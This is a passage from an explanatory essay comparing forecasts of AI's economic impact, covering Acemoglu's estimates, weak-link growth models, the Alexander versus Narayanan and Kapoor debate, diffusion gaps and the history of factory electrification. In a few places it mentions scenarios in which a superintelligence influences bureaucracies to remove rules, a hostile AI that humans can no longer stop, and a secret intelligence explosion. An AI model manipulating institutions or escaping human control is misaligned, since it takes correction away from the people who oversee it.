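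The published paper, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), treats 0.66% as an upper limit because early studies mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. AI will have more trouble with tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success, and allowing for this lowers the figure to less than 0.53%.

Acemoglu multiplies the fraction of tasks by the average saving, following Hulten's theorem, which works well for small changes. This calculation does not include the elasticity of substitution. His estimate is low because both inputs are low, so someone could reject the weak-link model entirely and still accept his estimate, or accept the model and reject the estimate. The calculation also leaves out AI that speeds up invention, which is the main source of growth in the fast scenarios. Even with both inputs at 40%, it would give a rise of only 16% in ten years,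 or about 1.5% a year.

He has hardly changed his forecast since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expected about 0.55% over the next decade. Inc. Russia summarised a more recent essay in which he explained his reasoning in round numbers. He expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the American economy, and that over ten years firms will automate a quarter of these, or 5% of all work. He concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but sees few ready-made applications that change how firms produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won't take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling the 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate" and gives his GDP forecast as about 1.5% over the decade.

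Other economists have used similar methods with larger inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, more than Acemoglu's total for a decade. At the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2026, an economist from the OECD estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points a year for the United States. Kwon (2026), who covered the meeting for the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, reported that Peter McCrory, the chief economist of the AI company Anthropic, thought today's models could add about 1.8 points a year to growth in output per worker if applied across the economy. McCrory said this might be too high because of bottlenecks, or too low because models will improve.

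All these estimates are far below the 18% annual GDP growth in the economist Anton Korinek's most extreme scenarios, as AI Frontiers notes in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Productivity statistics cannot yet show which forecasts are right. Syverson (2026) finds convincing gains in a few business settings but is uncertain about an effect on the whole economy.

A large survey shows that many economists would expect moderate growth even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study led by Ezra Karger, collected predictions from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI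 surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Even in that scenario, economists predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that disagreement about what AI will be able to do explained only 5.2% of the variation in the survey's forecasts. Most of the disagreement was about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, so better tests of AI models would not resolve it.

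### Growth from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, disagree with both the low estimates and the plot of *AI 2027*. They think very fast growth is possible, but expect it to come from AI doing many kinds of work throughout the economy, not from automated research alone. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, is one of several works that Jones and Tonetti cite as raising the possibility of explosive growth.

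A model in Aghion and colleagues' chapter shows why growth could speed up even if research were not automated. In today's economy, firms can build more machines but not more people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines could do every task, each new machine would also add labor, and this limit would disappear. The economy would then grow at a rate equal to the share of output invested times output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

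Jones and Tonetti assume, in round numbers, that firms and governments in the present economy invest 20% of output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. Each unit of capital then yields 0.4 units of output a year. If the same numbers held in an economy run entirely by machines, it would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or only 3% a year. If investment rose to half of output, growth would be 15%. If machines also became twice as productive, it would be 35%. Full automation therefore makes very fast growth possible, but that growth still requires huge investment or much better machines.

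Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Acemoglu about how much work AI will do. He estimates that it will do about 5% of tasks within ten years, while they consider AI that can replace human labour generally. His calculation is designed for small changes, so it cannot show whether such AI will exist. They also disagree with *AI 2027*, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI at one company produce superintelligence before most of the economy has changed. They doubt that research can get so far ahead of everything else. Research, like the rest of the economy, consists of many tasks, and economists disagree about how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

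Aghion and colleagues also consider superintelligence that arrives before the rest of the economy changes. If physical tasks are essential, which they think nobody would dispute, an explosion of intelligence might directly raise output only modestly. Output would explode if the superintelligence could also keep improving physical work without limit. *AI 2027* depends on something close to this, since its superintelligence designs the robots and factories. Aghion and colleagues are uncertain whether such improvement is possible, partly because natural laws constrain some processes. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits.

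The economists also argue that new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which would slow an AI down as well. They compare research to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Research also slows because people need ever more years of study to learn what others have already discovered, but an AI might avoid this problem.

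### When no task needs a human

The ceilings exist only because some tasks still need people. They rise without limit as the human share approaches zero, and disappear when it reaches zero. A supporter of the fast scenarios can therefore accept the whole weak-link model and reply that AI and robots will soon do every task.

Jones and Tonetti accept this conclusion. In their model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If 5% of tasks always need people, output stays finite, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Better robots could take over the rewiring, but people might keep playing professional sport because spectators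 prefer human players.

The economists answer that the last tasks take a long time to automate. In the slower simulation, the paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even in the faster one, the explosion comes about 40 years after the start in 2020. In the working-paper version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also writes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

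These dates depend mostly on the initial rate of automation. Machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year at the start of the slower simulation and 4% in the faster one. At a constant 4%, half of the remaining tasks would still be human after 17 years. In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes people at every cognitive task within about a year of the first superhuman coder. Jones and Tonetti took their rates from past automation, including its fastest case, and they assume, but don't show, that AI will resemble it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this assumption. It predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% by 2040.

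Weak links might also make some dangers arrive sooner. Jones notes that damaging a single link can do great harm when production depends on all of them. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system, even if most other work still needed people and growth had barely changed.

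## The reply from the authors of AI 2027

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He disputes six of their theses, two of which are about speed: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and that strict limits hold back AI progress itself. He expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models would make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. But much of his argument about adoption doesn't depend on that loop.

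### Bold adopters and cautious ones

Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of these systems still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They concluded that AI spreads very slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander replies that they looked only at the most conservative users, but the most aggressive ones will determine the speed.

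Alexander thinks older AI tools spread slowly because an institution had to commit to them. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital's medical director had to consult everyone involved, pay an AI company millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and send doctors on training courses. Even the boldest hospitals are fairly careful. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type a question. Alexander is a doctor, and he and his colleagues often give a chatbot a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. Because chatbots are general and in some ways like a person, people can consult them much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Millions do so without waiting for their employers to adopt the technology, often against company policy.

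As evidence, he cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also doubts that people in power are more careful. The tariff rates that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 resembled those that four popular AI models recommended when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI but would not say who had done the calculation.

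Narayanan and Kapoor think such surveys mislead. In an American Medical Association survey discussed in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sensible use, since even an unreliable AI can catch errors. The 76% and 12% figures come from separate surveys that asked different questions, so neither is enough to establish how much doctors rely on AI. But Alexander's own use of AI is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because he still decides on the treatment.

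Use by individuals is therefore an early part of diffusion. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is true, but those few minutes matter because Amazon spent many years building warehouses and delivery networks. His tariff example is better. One official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session, and it could affect the whole economy because the government already has the power to impose tariffs.

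A study published while Alexander was writing found that AI tools made programmers slower. Alexander thinks this helps his case, because if people adopt AI this quickly when it slows them down, they will adopt useful AI even faster. The finding also means that rapid adoption doesn't prove that productivity is rising.

Whether the boldest or the slowest users set the pace depends on how they are connected. If one of two competing law firms uses AI well, the other has to follow or lose business. But both firms have to wait for the same court, and when one organisation can't continue until another has done its part, the economists' weak-link argument applies and the slowest sets the pace. Alexander's argument works best for people who can act alone, and most of his examples are of such people.

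### Three early adopters

The plot of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on most firms adopting AI early. Alexander writes that the case for AI's importance rests mostly on the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military.

The objection that AI will be adopted slowly is weakest for the AI companies. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can start using a new one before they sell it, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Even with fast adoption, we don't know how much faster research would go, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

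Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He sees another possible feedback loop here, because AI that helps officials write the rules may also affect how they regulate AI. He also points to contracts worth $800 million that the Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before a similar step in the scenario. These contracts only show that the department plans to use AI, and its slow progress in the scenario illustrates how long it can take to act on such plans.

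Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Alexander thinks this undermines their reassurance about arms races. The American military depends on models from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google, so a government that fears falling behind China may be unwilling to restrain those companies. This is a gap in the normal technology view, since the AI 2027 scenario relies on this kind of pressure.

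But the three adopters are not enough to transform the economy. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Quick adoption by AI companies helps only with the first kind. Alexander concedes in his reply that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories, though he thinks people can overcome the barriers with AI's help.

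A few adopters could be enough to cause serious harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By their account, Thompson accepts their argument about slow effects on jobs but not their argument about danger. They answer that the two arguments are separate, since an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. They base their hope of safety on defenders being able to keep up. For example, programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders had the same programs and better access to the systems they were protecting.

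Slow diffusion makes this defence harder. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to protect themselves with AI, but these organisations will probably be among the slow adopters. They recognise that this defence requires investment and planning, and that the American federal government is not known for doing such work well. If attackers adopt AI quickly and defenders adopt it slowly, it could become dangerous well before it is economically important.

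The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on rapid industrial growth as well as rapid research, because it comes only once the robot economy can run without people.

### Whether superintelligence could remove the obstacles

The fast scenarios rely on the AI itself to get from three adopters to a new economy. Alexander writes that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

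This reply assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor deny, that a company could build superintelligence before dealing with the obstacles outside the laboratory. They therefore have no reason to consider how it would affect those obstacles afterwards. But the argument isn't circular against someone who accepts that automated research will produce superintelligence and still expects the economy to take decades to change. That person has to explain why a superintelligence could not speed up the change.

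Influence can change rules but not physical limits, and even some rules may be hard to change by persuasion. For example, officials already know that air traffic control is out of date, so a better argument for modernising it might achieve little.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to be little better than trained people at persuasion, but Alexander sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. The most talented person in a city of a million usually surpasses the most talented in a village of 100, and someone who had never left the village would have a poor idea of how charismatic a person can be. The best person we have seen is therefore a bad guide to the limit, but the example doesn't show how far above us the limit is. Alexander admits in a footnote that for forecasting, at least, it could be exactly where we are now.

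Cutting red tape might not take superhuman persuasion. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments waive rules because each fears the other, and they would probably see this as in their own interest. People whose income depends on the rules, such as members of a licensed profession, would be harder to win over. So the claim is most plausible for special zones and weapons factories, where a worried government can waive the rules itself, and least plausible for work that needs the consent of many people.

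### Growth that is continuous and fast

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, because nothing in his team's model happens in a single jump. But he argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

"Gradual" can mean either that there are no jumps or that change is slow. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in a year and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take about six and a half years, and the next ten take a little over two. The ability never jumps, yet an institution that needs five years to adapt would cope with the early doublings but not the later ones. Continuity is therefore not an objection to the fast scenarios, nor is it evidence for them, since slow growth is also continuous.

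Fast growth can also be brief. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year with ordinary human research. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits after five to ten years, the AI would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. Faster research would not raise those limits, so how much it would achieve depends on how much is left to discover, which nobody knows.

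Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI research is already slower than it looks. Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Alexander accepts that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could anything else, but says the measures he prefers, such as the research group Epoch's work on algorithmic progress, show the field advancing very quickly. Both sides could be right, because researchers can make a method much more efficient without replacing the idea behind it.

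### Where each side sees the crux

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the essay point by point. They wrote in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that the essay was a good-faith effort but mostly talked past them, and that they would probably talk past Alexander if they wrote a rebuttal. They prefer moderated conversations, in which each side can ask what the other means.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the argument over their prediction about forecasting. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the highest possible score in a forecasting contest. But Narayanan and Kapoor had never claimed that biology sets the limit, and they asked whether Alexander thought they would expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. Alexander had discussed how better tools raise human ability, but he saw this as evidence against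 their view, while they consider it central to their argument. Even with this sorted out, the two sides still disagree about whether an AI working alone can clearly beat a team of people with simpler software, which can be tested.

The two sides also disagree about which question matters most. Alexander calls self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and is surprised that the original essay says so little about it. Without self-improvement, most of the reasons for his timeline would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view does not depend on it, because of the external bottlenecks.

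Their complaint is fair for hospitals and law firms, since a better model doesn't change how a court works. It is less convincing for the AI companies, which have the fewest external bottlenecks and are the only ones that must adopt AI quickly for the research claim to hold. Here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their further claim that strong AGI needs a feedback loop with the real world, which would make AI companies wait for slower adopters. Alexander replies that future AI may learn from far less data. If he is right, three early adopters could be enough to start the process, and how quickly everyone else adopts AI would affect only what follows.

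### The argument a year later

*AI is not normal technology*, the 2026 post also published on LessWrong, repeats many of Alexander's points with newer evidence. It rejects the comparison with personal computers that Narayanan and Kapoor used to question how fast AI was spreading. It argues that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to catch on. It also objects that a survey of adults doesn't count companies that build AI into their own software, and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

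Its most useful new evidence is about programming. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that better general models don't remove the need for work on each product. A social network's recommendation system, for instance, may need about a million lines of code besides the model. A year later, some companies were writing very little code by hand, and according to the post, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code. The post says their claim is already false, which goes too far, since the product still needs the code even if an AI writes it. But if the code takes much less work to write, companies can turn a new model into products much sooner, which weakens one of the speed limits in the normal technology view.

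The post also challenges the idea that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for many years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. The post estimates that the human had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where they think machines win through speed. The post responds with examples from other fields. It says humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and it cites recent AI proofs in mathematics. These examples are good evidence that human limits can lie far below what is possible. But people can check the answers in both fields, so the examples are weaker evidence about running a company or advising a government.

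The post concedes much of the fast case on the economy. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses all humans at all tasks eight years before that.

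## The date a capability arrives and the date the economy changes

Someone who thinks AI will surpass human experts in 2027 and someone who thinks the labour market will look familiar in 2035 could both be right, because years may pass between the arrival of a capability and its effects on the economy. People who argue about AI "timelines" often don't say which of the two they are dating, and part of their disagreement disappears once they do.

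People with very different timelines can also agree about benchmark scores. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial disagreement between them is how much benchmark scores show about how close AGI is.

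### What the two teams agree on

The joint essay in Asterisk came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none, and Carlini then wrote the first draft of a statement of what both teams believed.

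The statement gives a reason to expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When a machine takes over a task, the person who did it can usually move to one that machines can't yet do. Likewise, automating one part of AI research leaves another part to limit the pace. Both teams accept that strong AGI would break this pattern, because it would also be better than people at learning new tasks.

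Both teams expected the world of early 2029 to look basically the same as when they wrote, with people still employed to do most things. They also expected AI not to be discovering new science on its own yet, which the mathematical results of 2026 have made less certain. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed to this "only barely". They added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches the best people at most jobs long before it matches them at nearly all.

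The teams disagree over whether a company could build strong AGI in its laboratory, and the answer also affects how far apart the two dates can be. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together. If they are right, the dates can't be far apart, because AI has to spread through the economy to become that capable. Otherwise, the capability could exist for years before most firms change anything.

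### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that an explosion had happened and the bomb affected the world immediately. They think AGI would have neither property.

To argue that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived, they consider three kinds of definition. Some define AGI by its effects, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it described systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". But whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so laboratory tests of the AI can't settle the question. Others define AGI by what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands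 cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. Most definitions use test results, but a system can pass the tests without being much use at work.

People disagreed widely about OpenAI's o3 model. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people were thinking of different kinds of work, some of which are much closer to automation than others.

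Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once allowed OpenAI's board to declare that AGI had arrived and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, from the newsletter natlikethat, the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

The claim that AGI would have no immediate effect relies on slow diffusion and on people moving to tasks that machines can't do. That argument is persuasive for weaker senses of AGI, such as a better version of o3, but it doesn't work for strong AGI, as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted six months later when they signed the joint statement. So when a company announces that it has built "AGI", we can infer little about the economy until we know which kind it means.

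The argument also affects how much a short lead is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor think American export controls on chips delay China by a few months at most, which matters little if the benefits take decades to spread. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a lead of a few months determines who controls superintelligence.

### Automated research as a milestone

Supporters of the fast scenarios can agree that "AGI" has no clear arrival date and still say that the automation of AI research has one. Their argument depends on how quickly one company's research goes, even if hardly any other firm uses its models.

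The AI Futures Project forecasts the date a capability arrives separately from the economy. One model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from the coding uplift, the factor by which AI currently speeds up programming, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates the uplift at 2, so the quantity that grows is 1. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that uplift, the quantity would be 0.04 and would need between four and five more doublings to reach the same point. The forecast depends heavily on the current uplift, which researchers have trouble measuring, but not on how widely organizations such as hospitals have adopted AI.

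There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's November 2026 assessment of the company, cited in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), found that since October 2025 its models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. That is a much smaller speed-up than those in *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor would question what the benchmarks measure.

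*AGI is not a milestone* leaves some room for this possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor write that either AGI or recursive self-improvement could exist without the other. They doubt that self-improvement will go very far, but concede that it could cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if diffusion stays slow, and they want early warning of it. In the joint statement, both teams say governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

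### Adding the delay to the arrival date

Scott Alexander gives probability distributions for both dates in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, so the two forecasts can be combined. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AGI's arrival and the point when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 10.

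The median of ten years is a rough judgment. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster. He attributes most of the chance of a longer gap to regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

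To find the chance that AI does half of these jobs by some year T, take each possible arrival year, multiply its probability by the chance that the gap is short enough to end by T, and add the results:

P(half the jobs by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year a) × P(gap ≤ T − a)

One Astral Codex Ten reader worked out the simplest case in the comments. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 times a 25% chance of a gap under 3 years gives 1/16, or about 6%, for 2030. Including other routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2029 followed by a one-year gap, raises the figure to about 8%.

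The table's figures for later years depend on an assumption about long gaps, because Alexander gives no 75% figure. He thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. The table uses a 75% chance that the gap is under 20 years, the time he gives for personal computers, and spreads the probability evenly within each of his ranges.

| By the end of | AGI exists | AI does half of knowledge jobs, if the gap is independent of the arrival date | The same, if earlier AGI always means a shorter gap | The same, if AGI is certain to arrive at the end of 2027 |
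|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 39% |
| 2040 | 64% | 30% | 43% | 58% |
| 2045 | 75% | 41% | 51% | 70% |

If the gap between AGI and its impact is independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of impact is about 39% by 2044 and still below 50% by 2045, eleven years after the median date for AGI. The chance is this low because a long delay in either step is enough to miss the date. Adding Alexander's two medians gives 2044, but that is the median date of impact only if early arrival always goes with a short gap.

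The last column shows that the economic claim in *AI 2027* requires more than early AGI. Someone who was certain of AGI in 2027 and accepted Alexander's distribution for the gap would still think it unlikely that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. The scenario has mass job losses by the middle of 2028, so it also requires the gap to fall in the shortest quarter of his distribution.

The gap between the two dates probably depends on when AGI arrives. Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement could bring AGI sooner, and a very capable AI could then organise its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department and training the staff. In that case, an early AGI would tend to come with a short gap. But an early AGI might also arrive when there are too few data centres and no rules for using it, which would lengthen the gap. The scenario Alexander considers most likely has AGI in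 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, earlier than the median in either of the middle columns.

All his dates are for a world with no international pause on AI research. He gives about a 40% chance that America and China agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI, so his overall expectation should be later than the dates in the table. AI could also do half the work without half the workers losing their jobs. In the comments, Alexander says he isn't sure employment would collapse, since the market for programmers has barely changed even with AI writing most code.

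By his figures, superhuman AI may also come before the economy has absorbed AGI. He gives a 50% chance that AI becomes obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within 4 years of AGI, and a 75% chance within 10. If this delay and the diffusion gap are independent, superhuman AI comes first in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. AI could then already be superhuman while the economy was still changing slowly.

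Alexander is less sure about AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in a year, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years of AGI. He writes that inventors may need to see many people using one generation of technology before they can design the next. If so, and if each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of progress into one year. For this kind of AI, he partly accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion limits invention.

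### Direction, speed and scale

The table varies only how soon a change comes. People can also disagree about how large it will be, and about whether AI is heading that way at all. Williams separates this question of direction from speed and scale in three claims that he attributes to people who expect superintelligence soon: that AI will automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards.

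Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale of the transformation. For example, the ten-year gap in Alexander's forecast delays the transformation but doesn't make it less likely to happen eventually. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept much of the predicted direction of change.

People can agree that growth will speed up and still disagree widely about how much, since 4% a year and 30% a year would both be faster than today's rate.

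### Surveys that ask about both dates

A large expert survey gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both are forecasts of capability, because the survey defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the survey but treats the later date as one that requires economic deployment, which would mean the experts expect a 69-year lag between capability and deployment. Much of that gap may come from asking about occupations instead of tasks, so it is poor evidence about diffusion.

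*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates the two dates more carefully. Karger and his co-authors told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance but still forecast economic growth close to its usual rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, their reasons included the decades earlier technologies took to affect productivity, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power plants.

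AI experts expected larger effects from the same capabilities than economists did. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 5.3% a year, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, compared with 3.5% for economists. The economists were very unsure, with 80% intervals from 1% to 7%.

As in the survey overall, people's forecasts of growth in 2030 differed more because they disagreed about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about how capable AI would be. The first disagreement accounted for 16.1% of the variance in forecasts and the second for 0.3%, according to a passage quoted by the blog Bayesian Investor. The blogger expects the effects on the whole economy to become obvious around early 2030, and thinks he disagrees with the median respondent mostly about diffusion.

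The result is less clear for 2050, because the scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for 2030. Two people could assume the same rapid progress up to that year but expect very different AI over the next two decades. If one forecast much higher growth because she expected superintelligence in 2033, the difference would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics.

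## How fast AI is being adopted

People who expect a long delay between a capability and its economic effects often cite the electric motor. It worked well decades before it changed manufacturing, and historians know in some detail what happened during the delay.

### The electric factory

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving factory machines. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reports that electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used them. He calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use, so the standard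 example of slow diffusion was fast compared with other energy transitions.

The delay came largely from the factory buildings. According to an article on the History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Drive belts ran every machine at the same speed, and owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy and changed little else.

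The large gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. But few wanted to abandon a working factory, so many waited until they needed a new one. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the gap was more than 5% a year.

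How slow the adoption of electric motors looks depends on when one starts counting. Motors took 15 years from their first use in a factory to reach a share of just under 5%, then only about 20 more to reach 50%. AI has largely skipped the early stage because people already own the computers and phones it runs on. It may still have to go through the later stage, in which factory owners worked out how to redesign their factories once power could be delivered anywhere in them.

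Facebook is a good counterexample to slow adoption. It reached a billion users in about eight and a half years, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. People could join in a few minutes without rebuilding anything first. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe adopts AI in much the same way. But an insurance company that wants AI to settle claims has to change its procedures, staff and liability rules, which is closer to redesigning a factory.

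### Access, use, intensity and reorganised work

The two sides disagree about how fast AI has been adopted over the same few years, in large part because they measure different things. Alexander writes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" that adoption is unprecedentedly rapid, and add that each side grows more certain as more evidence comes out.

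| What is measured | Electricity in America | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who could use it | Few homes or factories had a supply in the 1880s | Nearly anyone online, within months of a release |
| Use: who uses it at all | 3% of homes had electric light in 1899 | 1.2 billion people a week use ChatGPT; about 22% of American firms use some AI |
| Intensity: how much of the work it does | Under 5% of factory drive in 1899, about 78% in 1929 | 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024 |
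| Reorganised work: how far people have changed what they do | Factories designed around small motors, mostly after 1918 | No direct count; surveys of profits and employment give hints |

Each row tends to lag behind the one above it. A company can give every employee a chatbot in a day, but they may use it for only minutes a week, and the company may work exactly as before. The well-known figures for factories are shares of machine power, so they belong in the third row and shouldn't be compared with the number of ChatGPT users. A fairer comparison is with the share of work hours that involve AI, which reached a few percent at most less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took 15 years to reach about the same share of machine power. By this measure AI adoption has started faster, though counting hours in which someone consults a chatbot measures use less precisely than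 counting horsepower.

### The race to 100 million users

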